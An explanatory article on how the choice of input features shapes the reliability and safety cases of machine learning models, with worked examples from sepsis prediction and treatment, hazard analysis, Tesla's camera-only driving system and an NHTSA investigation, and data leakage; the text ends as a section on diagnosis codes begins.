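# How the choice of input features affects the reliability and safety assurance of machine learning models

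## Input features, distribution shift and safety cases

A machine learning model learns from past cases to predict something about new ones. Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may be getting worse, and carmakers use them to find road signs in camera images. An *input feature*, or input, is a measured or computed quantity that a model receives to make a prediction. The *target* is the quantity or event that the designers want the model to predict. The choice of inputs limits what a model can learn and determines which changes in the world can make its predictions less reliable. Where a wrong prediction can injure someone, engineers have to justify their choice of inputs along with the rest of the system.

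### From raw data to inputs

The invented data below are for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients. Blood levels of lactate often rise in severe sepsis.

| Patient | Age | Mean temperature, last 24 h (°C) | Latest lactate (mmol/L) | Antibiotic ordered | Admitted from | Sepsis within 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 38.4 | 3.1 | yes | nursing home | yes |
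| B | 45 | 37.0 | 1.0 | no | home | no |
| C | 63 | 38.6 | 1.2 | no | home | no |
| D | 82 | 36.4 | 2.8 | yes | nursing home | yes |

The last column is the target, and the five columns from age to place of admission are the inputs. Hospital records are rarely this tidy, since they include temperature readings taken at odd hours, laboratory results that arrive long after the blood sample, and free text. Turning such records into inputs is called *feature engineering*. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* divides it into two steps: deciding which features might be useful, and converting the raw data into efficient versions of them. Patient A's temperature of 38.4 is the mean of three readings, 37.8, 38.5 and 38.9. Most models work on numbers, so the place of admission becomes three numbers, one for each possible origin (home, nursing home, another hospital). Patient A came from a nursing home,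 which gets a 1, and the other two get a 0. Patient A is therefore represented by seven numbers: 71, 38.4, 3.1, 1, 0, 1, 0. This list is the feature vector, written X, and the target is written Y.

Every conversion of patient records into features discards information. A mean temperature of 38.4°C, for example, hides that the patient's temperature was rising. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks from 91 features, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data. They averaged measurements over 24-hour steps and filled gaps with the previous value, then filled any remaining gaps with later values. After that step, a new result and a copy of an old one look identical in the feature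 vector. Adding diagnosis codes to the features improved the model's overall performance but widened the differences in performance between diagnostic groups.

### Inputs that nobody lists

Many models don't take their inputs from a table of columns. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a road-sign detector that receives frames from a video camera. A single high-definition frame holds over six million values (1,920 by 1,080 pixels in three colours), so nobody reviews them one by one. The designers still choose the inputs when they pick the sensor and decide how to scale and crop the image.

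The effect of scaling is easy to overlook. On a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away covers about 16 of the 1,920 pixels across the frame. Shrinking the frame to 640 pixels across, a convenient size for many detectors, leaves about five. Cropping also removes information. The detector in the example draws a box around each object and passes only the contents of the box to a classifier, which therefore cannot use the layout of the road around the sign. Sometimes cropping helps by removing a misleading background. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears, and a tight crop would have removed most of the snow.

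Image files also carry metadata, such as the make of the scanner or the time of the scan, which developers can choose to include as model inputs. Excluding these fields does not always remove the information, because a scanner can also affect the pixels in identifiable ways. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) cites a hip-fracture model that relied on particular scanner models and technicians.

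A large language model's input is its prompt, which in a working product usually contains the user's question, the operator's instructions and any documents that a search step has added. People choose the model's inputs when they decide which collection the search covers, how many passages it returns and whether superseded versions stay in the collection. A model that answers questions about drug doses from a withdrawn guideline has a bad input, even if it reproduces the guideline accurately.

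### Distribution shift

An *environment* is a setting, such as a hospital, a region or a period, whose data follow one distribution. P(X, Y) denotes the distribution of inputs and target together, that is, how often each combination occurs. It splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how common each kind of patient is. P(Y | X) is the probability of the target given the inputs, such as the proportion of patients with particular measurements who develop sepsis. *Distribution shift* means that P(X, Y) differs between the training data and the data in use. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, distinguish changes in P(X) (covariate shift), P(Y) (label shift) and P(Y | X) (concept shift).

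P(X) can change simply because clinicians order tests differently. At one of the Toronto hospitals, the number of BNP tests (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer tests (a marker of blood clots) changed, and Subasri and colleagues detected a shift each time. The model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not; 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It is hard to guess which changes will matter. Finlayson and colleagues list the move to a more sensitive troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks, as an example of shift, but the same upgrade at two Toronto hospitals produced no shift that the monitoring could detect.

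P(Y) changes when the condition becomes more or less common. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, against 27 of 103 from Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. Such a change alters the meaning of a result even when the model finds the same fraction of cancers. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* used development data in which 73.9% of patients had benign disease and test data in which 52.2% did. If a model catches 90% of cancers and clears 90% of patients with benign disease in both groups, 3.8% of the patients it clears in the development data have cancer, compared with 9.2% in the test data.

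The thyroid arithmetic also exposes a trap in the terminology. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the shifts strictly, by what stays fixed: under covariate shift P(Y | X) does not move, and under label shift P(X | Y) does not move. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

so a strict label shift normally changes P(Y | X) too, as it did for the patients the model cleared. The names are only useful together with a statement of what stays the same. In practice, Gardner and colleagues note, almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three.

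The standard example of a change in P(Y | X) that does not come from prevalence alone is fever in 2020. In April of that year, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert, made by the medical-record software company Epic Systems, because of spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, say that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Patients like Patient C in the table, feverish but not septic, had become common. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 although the number of patients fell by 35%. The study did not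 measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker population on the wards, so some of the rise probably reflects a change in P(X).

The usual test of a model detects none of these shifts. Developers set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest and count the errors on the part they set aside. Both parts come from the same source, so the result estimates the average error under the training distribution, not under the distribution in use. More test data from that source only makes this estimate more precise. A hospital that set aside a million patient records in 2019 would still have had no information about fever in April 2020.

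*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports that a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 performed worse on patients from 2017–2019 than on patients from its own period. For every 100 admissions, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms in the later period. Gardner and colleagues compared accuracy on unseen cases inside and outside the training environments for 15 tasks. Accuracy outside was 5.9 percentage points lower for readmission of diabetic patients, 6.1 lower for sepsis and 6.3 lower for deaths among intensive-care patients. They had picked only tasks with a significant gap, so these figures show how large a drop can be but not how often one occurs.

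Held-out accuracy gives some information about accuracy in other settings. In the same experiments, higher accuracy inside the training environments went with higher accuracy outside them, and held-out accuracy plus the change in P(Y) explained 99% of the variation in outside accuracy. However, developers seldom know the new P(Y) before deployment. A model can also rank cases well in a new setting but make poor decisions because its thresholds are no longer suitable. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AUC stayed at 0.98 in live use, but with thresholds set on historical data, the AI recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at two screening services. Both rates were above target, and the researchers had to reset the thresholds.

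### Hazards, safety requirements and safety cases

A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm. The STPA Handbook, a hazard analysis guide that Eclipse quotes, adds that the harm follows when the state occurs together with "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". A car that passes a stop sign at speed is in a hazardous state whether or not another car is coming. A *safety requirement* is a condition the model must meet to prevent a hazard or make it less likely.

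For the stop sign, Paterson and colleagues start from the number of signs per 1,000 miles that a car may acceptably miss, which they suggest setting by comparison with a careful human driver. They then take into account how many signs the car will meet, how many camera frames will show each sign, and how far the car needs to brake in bad conditions. From this they derive a requirement that the detector correctly find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A second requirement keeps the probability of a false detection below 1% per frame, because a car that stops for no reason could be hit from behind. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% would mean a false detection about every three seconds. That is tolerable only if a later component checks for the sign in several frames before the car responds, so a model's requirements have to be judged together with the system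 around it.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The definition from BSI, the British standards body, *safety case* (2023), likewise ties the claim to "a specific application in a specific operating environment", and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* definition requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Distribution shift matters because the claim is tied to a setting, and test results from one hospital are weak evidence of how a system will perform at another with different patients. AMLAS, a method from Paterson and colleagues, is used to build a safety case for a machine learning component.

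A model's reliability is how often it is right, while its safety depends on whether its errors cause harm in a given use. Nancy Leveson argues in her textbook *Engineering a Safer World* that a system can have either property without the other, and gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines too early. Every part worked as specified, but the software's designers had wrongly assumed that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed.

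A statistical model's average performance can hide the gap between reliability and safety. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model for images of the gut under distribution shift. The model still correctly identified 87.4% of healthy cases but only 41.7% of diseased ones. Among 1,000 people of whom 50 have the disease, this model would be right about 851 times and would miss 29 of the 50. A model that labelled everyone healthy would be right 950 times. When the model classified only the quarter of cases in which it was most confident and doctors handled the rest, the average of its two success rates on the cases it classified rose from 0.646 to 0.798. That arrangement saves less labour and is probably safer. Safety standards make the same distinction. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) applies to reliability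 only where risk to life results.

### Four ways an input choice can fail

A needed input may be missing. Patient D has sepsis without a fever, as can happen in someone who takes steroids, and the table has no column for medication. Adding more rows with the same columns will not supply that information. The National Academies give the example of cameras on a vehicle, which cannot see around a corner or behind another vehicle.

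An input is illegitimate if it carries information the model could not properly have at the time of use. For example, "antibiotic ordered" predicts sepsis very well in past patient records because doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, but an alert that depends on the order comes too late to prompt that suspicion. Epic's sepsis model seems to have had this weakness. On data from before patients received tests or treatment, its accuracy was no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

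An input may be unstable, meaning that its link with the outcome can change even if it is still measured accurately. Thermometers worked as well in April 2020 as in 2019, but a high temperature had become a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. Admission from a nursing home may also be unstable, because its link with sepsis depends on which patients the local homes send to hospital and how late they send them.

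Finally, an input may break in operation, so that the value reaching the model is wrong, late or missing even though the relationship the model learned still holds. If the lactate analyser goes down for a day, a rule that copies the last value forward will keep supplying yesterday's result as though it were new. Software changes can also break an input. Finlayson and colleagues warn that routine updates to a hospital's record system may change how it defines a variable, so that the model receives a different quantity under the old name.

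## Deriving the inputs from the hazards

Developers often start with the columns they have and keep the ones that improve accuracy. That search cannot reveal that a column is missing. Hazard-led input selection starts from the possible harm instead and has four steps:

1. List the hazards to which the model could contribute.
2. For each hazard, ask what the model would have to know to avoid it.
3. Write the answer as a requirement on the inputs.
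4. Check that the data can supply the input, both in the training records and at the moment of use.

Patient D had sepsis without a fever. The hazard in this case is that the alert stays silent for a septic patient whose medication suppresses fever. To avoid it, the model would need data on the medication, so the requirement might be that the model receives every current steroid prescription before it makes a prediction. In the fourth step, the designers would find that a hospital's prescribing system records what its own doctors order but may not record tablets that Patient D took at the nursing home last week. They could collect that information at admission, exclude such patients from the alert, or rely on another safeguard, such as a nurse's routine checks. The fourth step also covers timing, which seems to have been the problem with Epic's sepsis alert.

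### The York sepsis study

Severe sepsis can lower blood pressure dangerously. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. Nobody knows the best doses, so several groups have tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards which action to take in each state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) at the University of York adapted a model that Raghu and colleagues had published in 2017, found that it recommended abrupt changes of dose, and modified it. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) set out the hazard analysis for this work.

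The analysis starts from the York clinical workflow. A doctor proposes doses without help, then sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drugs. Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. Showing it after the doctor's proposal lets researchers measure how far the model changes doctors' decisions, including through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily.

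Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine learning engineers examined this workflow with SHARD, which adapts a technique for studying flows through chemical plants to flows of information through a system. Analysts apply five guidewords (omission, commission, early, late and incorrect) to each flow and ask whether the deviation could be dangerous. The team identified six hazards in the delivery of vasopressors.

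| Guideword | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Omission | No vasopressor given |
| Commission | Unnecessary vasopressor given |
| Late | Vasopressor delayed |
| Incorrect | Wrong vasopressor given |
| Incorrect | Wrong single dose given |
| Incorrect | Sudden change between two consecutive doses |

They left out "early" because researchers were still studying whether earlier treatment helps.

The study follows the last hazard in the table. Doctors normally raise or lower vasopressors gradually. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so the body reacts quickly to a new dose. A sharp drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause an irregular heartbeat or a stroke.

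The team worked backwards through the workflow from this hazard and listed 19 possible causes. Some had nothing to do with machine learning, such as a kinked line or a nurse's arithmetic error. Five came from the design and training of the model, one of which was that its inputs did not represent the patient's condition well enough. Another five involved bad data reaching the model, such as a different patient's test results or a value in the wrong unit. The team assigned those to the design of the user interface, since choosing better input features would not prevent them.

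Jia and colleagues then turned the causes into requirements. The main one was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". Beneath it, they required inputs "sufficient to allow the control of sudden changes in recommended dose". Four more requirements covered the reward, the cost function, the tuning and the selection of patients. The input requirement doesn't specify which features to use. To choose them, the team had to understand why the model made abrupt changes.

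### Why the model changed doses abruptly

The adapted model took 47 inputs for each patient, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment received. It chose among 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses. The median vasopressor doses at the five levels were 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. For each action, the model estimated Q, the expected total future reward after taking that action, and it recommended the action with the highest Q. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days and on changes in lactate and in a score of organ failure.

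Suppose the model estimates Q at 8.1 for no vasopressor and 8.0 for the highest dose. At the next step, the patient's lactate has risen slightly and the two values have swapped. The recommended dose goes from 0 to 0.786, although the estimates have hardly changed. The network treats the doses as separate options, and its training does not account for the harm that switching between them can cause.

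Reinforcement learning relies on the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The hazard here depends on two consecutive doses, so the state must include the earlier dose. The original inputs included the vasopressors a patient had received, so the model had some information about past dosing. However, it had no input for the size of the change in dose, and its training did not penalize large changes.

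Jia and colleagues altered both. They added an input, the relative change from the patient's previous vasopressor dose, and they added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L(θ) = E[(Q_target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ · max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ · max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

Here s is the patient's state, a the action and θ the network's weights. The first term penalises errors in the estimated value, and the second, which Raghu and colleagues had already used, discourages extreme values. The new third term adds a penalty when V_change, the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one, exceeds 0.75 in either direction. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

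The team tested the models on the records of 2,160 patients and noted the largest one-step change for each patient.

| | Clinicians | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a change above 0.75 | 60 (3%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (8%) |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value of the policy | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The number of patients with a sudden change fell by 77.5%. The modified model still made such changes for nearly three times as many patients as the clinicians did, yet the team judged that it met the requirement to be "close to clinician practice". A numerical limit set in advance would have made that judgement easier to check. A move from the second-lowest dose to the highest is a change of 0.746, which is below the threshold and so is neither penalised nor counted, even though the dose rises almost twentyfold. The 2020 paper's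 plots show smoother dosing in general, so the improvement probably does not come only from changes that fall below the threshold.

Modifying the model for safety reduced its advantage in estimated value over the clinicians from 3.74 points to 0.91, a loss of about three quarters. That probably overstates the real loss, because the reward did not directly count the harm from a sudden change. All these figures also come from old records, in which each patient's next state resulted from the doctor's dose, not the model's recommendation.

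The study does not show how much of the improvement came from the new input, because the team introduced the input and the penalty together and compared only the original model with the final one. Two more training runs, one with just the input and one with just the penalty, would have separated their effects.

It is doubtful that either change would have been enough alone. The added input could teach the model to avoid sudden dose changes only if they went with worse outcomes in the training records. The penalty, as printed, depends on the network's weights only through which dose has the highest Q. Most of the small weight adjustments made during training leave that dose unchanged, so the penalty would offer little guidance unless the code implements it differently. The modified model also recommended vasopressors less often, which by itself leaves fewer occasions for a sudden change. The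 study is good evidence that a hazard analysis can expose dangerous behaviour that a value estimate misses, but weak evidence that adding the input helped.

### The safety assessment of the AI Clinician

The best-known model of this kind is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018. They later assessed its safety with the York group, using AMLAS. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four decisions that clinicians would regard as dangerous and counts how often doctors had made them in 984,269 recorded decision points. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury.

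| Dangerous decision | How the data identify the situation | Doctors' rate |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite low blood pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 53.7% of 29,089 |
| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and probable lack of fluid | Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | 53.8% of 661 |
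| Maximum fluid despite probable fluid overload | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres accumulated | 37.4% of 9,409 |

The original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than the doctors in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision, a value chosen by trial and error. Across all four situations, the doctors made 21,489 dangerous decisions, the original model recommended 20,079, and the retrained model recommended 18,929. The retrained model's total was 12% lower than the doctors' but only about 6% lower than the original model's.

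This time the researchers changed the reward but not the inputs. Each of the four hazards concerns one decision in one situation, whereas a sudden change of dose can only be defined by comparing two consecutive doses. For choosing inputs, the assessment is most useful where the data were inadequate. To avoid withholding fluid from someone who needs it, a model needs a measure of how much fluid is in the patient's circulation. The records included central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which Festor and colleagues call a poor proxy but the closest approximation they had. A model could pass the test in the third row and still withhold fluid from a patient whose venous pressure was misleading.

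The records also lacked the reasons for treatment. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need an abnormally high blood pressure, and doctors may deliberately leave low pressure untreated in a patient who is dying. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited, but expected that some remained. Those cases inflate the doctors' apparent error rates and can teach a model that untreated low pressure is normal practice. If hospitals reliably recorded the goal of treatment, including it as an input would help separate deliberate decisions from mistakes.

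The researchers acknowledge that their list of hazards was also incomplete, and that a finished system should cover rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. The model would then need those diagnoses as inputs, or measurements from which it could infer them. In an account for the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Festor and Komorowski describe the next stage of the work as tests with clinicians in a simulated intensive-care unit, where they can react to information missing from the data.

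### Removing a sensor

A car's sensors largely determine which inputs its model can use. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

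Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that sensors that contradict each other confuse the system and add more risk than they remove, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese summary of public information. It adds that Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, then abandoned it on the grounds that it lowered the system's signal-to-noise ratio. According to the same summary, most large Chinese carmakers instead fit lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, as a backup for conditions in which cameras do badly.

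Each side is partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in strong glare the cameras miss a stopped car in 5% of encounters and raise a false alarm on 1% of clear stretches of road. For radar the figures are 10% and 2%, and the two sensors fail independently.

| Rule for braking | Stopped cars missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras alone | 5% | 1% |
| Either sensor reports a car | 0.5% | 3% |
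| Both sensors report a car | 14.5% | 0.02% |

Adding a sensor that is worse than the cameras cuts misses by a factor of ten under one rule for combining their outputs and nearly triples them under another. Musk's objection is therefore reasonable for systems that have no good way to resolve disagreements between sensors. Most designs that combine sensors do better than either simple rule by weighting each sensor according to the conditions.

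The case for redundant sensors depends on their failing independently. Two cameras that face the same low sun tend to fail together, so the second adds little. Radar has different weaknesses. Sun glare does not affect it and its radio waves pass through fog and dust, but ordinary car radar locates objects coarsely and can mistake a bridge for an obstacle. Radar can also help reveal camera faults, since the cameras may be impaired if radar detects a car where they show none. A camera-only system has to detect that impairment from the same images that glare has degraded.

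False alarms can be less dangerous than missed obstacles. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the regulator closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

### The investigation of crashes in reduced visibility

The four steps give two possible requirements for a car that approaches a vehicle hidden by glare, fog or dust. The system could have a sensor that still detects the vehicle, or it could detect when visibility is too short and respond in time. Tesla chose the second option when it moved to cameras alone, adding software to detect degraded vision and alert the driver.

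A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers 29 metres a second. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 104 metres to stop. For a stationary obstacle, the alert must therefore come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it, and earlier if the driver has stopped paying attention.

The US regulator is investigating this software. Its opening report, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the problem broadly as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency was examining six more crashes for a possible connection.

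In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes identified through Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have caused under-reporting.

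These findings are not a ruling that the cars are defective. NHTSA wrote that the data "raise concerns", and its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), still refers to an "alleged defect". The alleged defect is a failure to detect degraded vision and warn the driver, not the absence of radar, and the agency has not found that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. It could order better warnings without deciding which sensors a car needs.

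Much of the press coverage concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's letter shows that Tesla had already submitted the document and that the agency now wants the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) instead describes the agency as demanding the document itself. NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, but the letter does not describe its contents, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla understood.

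Other claims come only from news reports. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese account of Electrek's story, repeats earlier reports that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. It also quotes private messages in which Musk reportedly conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no satisfactory radar was available. If the messages are accurately reported, this argument differs from the one about conflicting sensors, and better radar would answer it.

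Nine crashes cannot show whether removing radar made the cars less safe, because that requires comparing crash rates with and without radar in similar conditions. The July letter asks for some of the necessary data: miles driven each month in each mode, tests from before and after the 2021 change, and the distance at which each sensor detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks about "direct photon counting", a technique that Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026 the regulator did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

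Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the radar document and on tests around the 2021 change. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pursues a recall, and this one covers about 3.2 million vehicles, 快科技 reports. In early December, 试驾备忘录 reported that the investigation was still under way and that a version of FSD released in November adjusts the car's speed in bad weather. This safeguard requires a reliable estimate of how far the cameras can see, but no new sensor.

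A requirement to alert the driver in time protects people only if there is a driver who can respond. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified them, a matter separate from visibility. A Cybercab has no driver to alert, so the vehicle itself must either detect the obstacle or slow down enough to stop within the distance it can see.

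## Removing inputs that are unavailable or reveal the answer

A hazard analysis gives designers a list of inputs that the model needs, but some of these, and many of the columns already in the data, are unusable because they arrive too late or come from someone who already knew the answer. *Leakage* is the use, in training or testing, of information that the model could not legitimately have in service. Old records cover the whole course of each case, including how it ended, so a leaking input raises accuracy in testing and then fails in live use. Because good test results don't rule out leakage, designers have to trace where each input comes from.

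### The timestamp audit

Designers first decide when the model will make its prediction. For each candidate input, they record when the value becomes available to the live system and who produces it. They exclude inputs that arrive after the prediction is made or come from someone who already knows or suspects the answer.

The time of an event often differs from the time the system learns of it. These invented entries concern a sepsis prediction for Patient A at 14:00.

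| Input | Time of event | Available to live system | Produced by | Use at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 13:30 | 13:40 | Nurse on a routine round | Yes |
| Lactate | 13:10 (blood sample) | 14:25 | Laboratory | No, only the previous result |
| Antibiotic order | 13:50 | 13:50 | Doctor who suspects infection | No |
| Admitted from | 09:00 | 09:20 | Admissions clerk | Yes |
| Diagnosis code | 09:00 (date of admission) | Six days later | Billing coder | No |

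A developer who selects training data by when each event happened would include the 13:10 lactate result, which the live model would not have for another 25 minutes. Computed inputs can also leak later information. A mean temperature for the calendar day includes evening readings, which a prediction made earlier that day could not use. Filling a gap with a later value causes the same problem if that value comes from after the prediction.

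The audit can miss unavailable inputs even when designers take timing seriously. In *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) built a model of depression in pregnancy from data on 5,372 women. They wanted to use it at the start of pregnancy, so they dropped 16 variables that exist only after the birth, such as low birth weight. The 15 remaining candidates included obstetric complications and the woman's rating of support from her maternity provider, both of which may be unknown at a first appointment.

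Timestamps may also not show when a value became available. US hospitals attach a "present on admission" flag to diagnosis codes, but coders assign the flag after they have assigned the codes, as Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. The flag records a later judgement about what was true at admission rather than what the hospital's computer held at the time. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* relies on this flag to select codes, and separately excludes those for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each value, and asking clinicians and data staff what the other timestamps mean. They also want papers to briefly state the source and assumed timing of each class of variable.

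### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) provides the best-known classification of leakage, with eight types in three groups.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not separate | No test set | Developers count errors on the cases the model learned from |
| | Joint pre-processing | Developers fill gaps with averages taken over all the data |
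| | Joint feature selection | Developers pick inputs by their performance on all the data |
| | Duplicates | The same record appears in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | No subtypes | Blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure |
| Test data from the wrong distribution | Temporal leakage | Test cases are older than training cases |
| | Dependent samples | Images of one patient appear in both sets |
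| | Sampling bias | An autism study leaves out borderline cases |

Kapoor and Narayanan use the word "leakage" broadly. They acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because it also causes performance to be overstated.

Illegitimate features are the only type of leakage that depends purely on which inputs a model receives, and they are hard to detect statistically. Carefully splitting the training and test data does not expose them, because the feature appears in both sets. Kapoor and Narayanan did not divide this type into subtypes because deciding whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the particular problem. In their example, a model predicts high blood pressure using whether a patient takes blood-pressure drugs. This information would not be available for new patients, and the prediction is trivial for patients already taking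 the drugs.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected published reviews that had found such errors. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields, and the 2023 version counted 294, also in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list of the same name at Princeton University had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

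These counts do not measure the rate of leakage across science, because people tend to review fields where they expect trouble. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their total as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. Seven of the 41 reviews on the 2024 list mention illegitimate features. The true share could well be higher, because recognizing an illegitimate input requires knowing how the data were produced, whereas any reader can notice a missing test set.

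One proposed remedy for leakage is the *model info sheet*, a set of 21 questions that researchers answer when they publish a model. The answers must support three claims: that the training and test data are cleanly separate, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test data come from the distribution the researchers want to draw conclusions about. Researchers may justify a whole group of features with one argument, which keeps the work manageable for a model with hundreds of inputs but makes a single illegitimate feature easier to miss.

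Kapoor and Narayanan tried the info sheets on research into predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers with complete code and data, four of which reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older, simpler method. They found leakage in all four and none in the other eight. One of the four used proxies for the target as inputs. With the errors corrected, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth. They report that the info sheets would have caught all of these errors, but they already knew where the errors were when they filled the sheets in. An author who does not realise that an input leaks can fill in the sheet incorrectly in good faith, and nobody else can check the answers without the code and data.

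### Diagnosis codes and hospital deaths

Ramadan and colleagues measured how well models can predict death in hospital from leaked information alone. The only inputs were the diagnosis codes for the same admission, which the hospital finalises after the patient has left. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients between 2008 and 2019. Patients died in 2.0% of these admissions.

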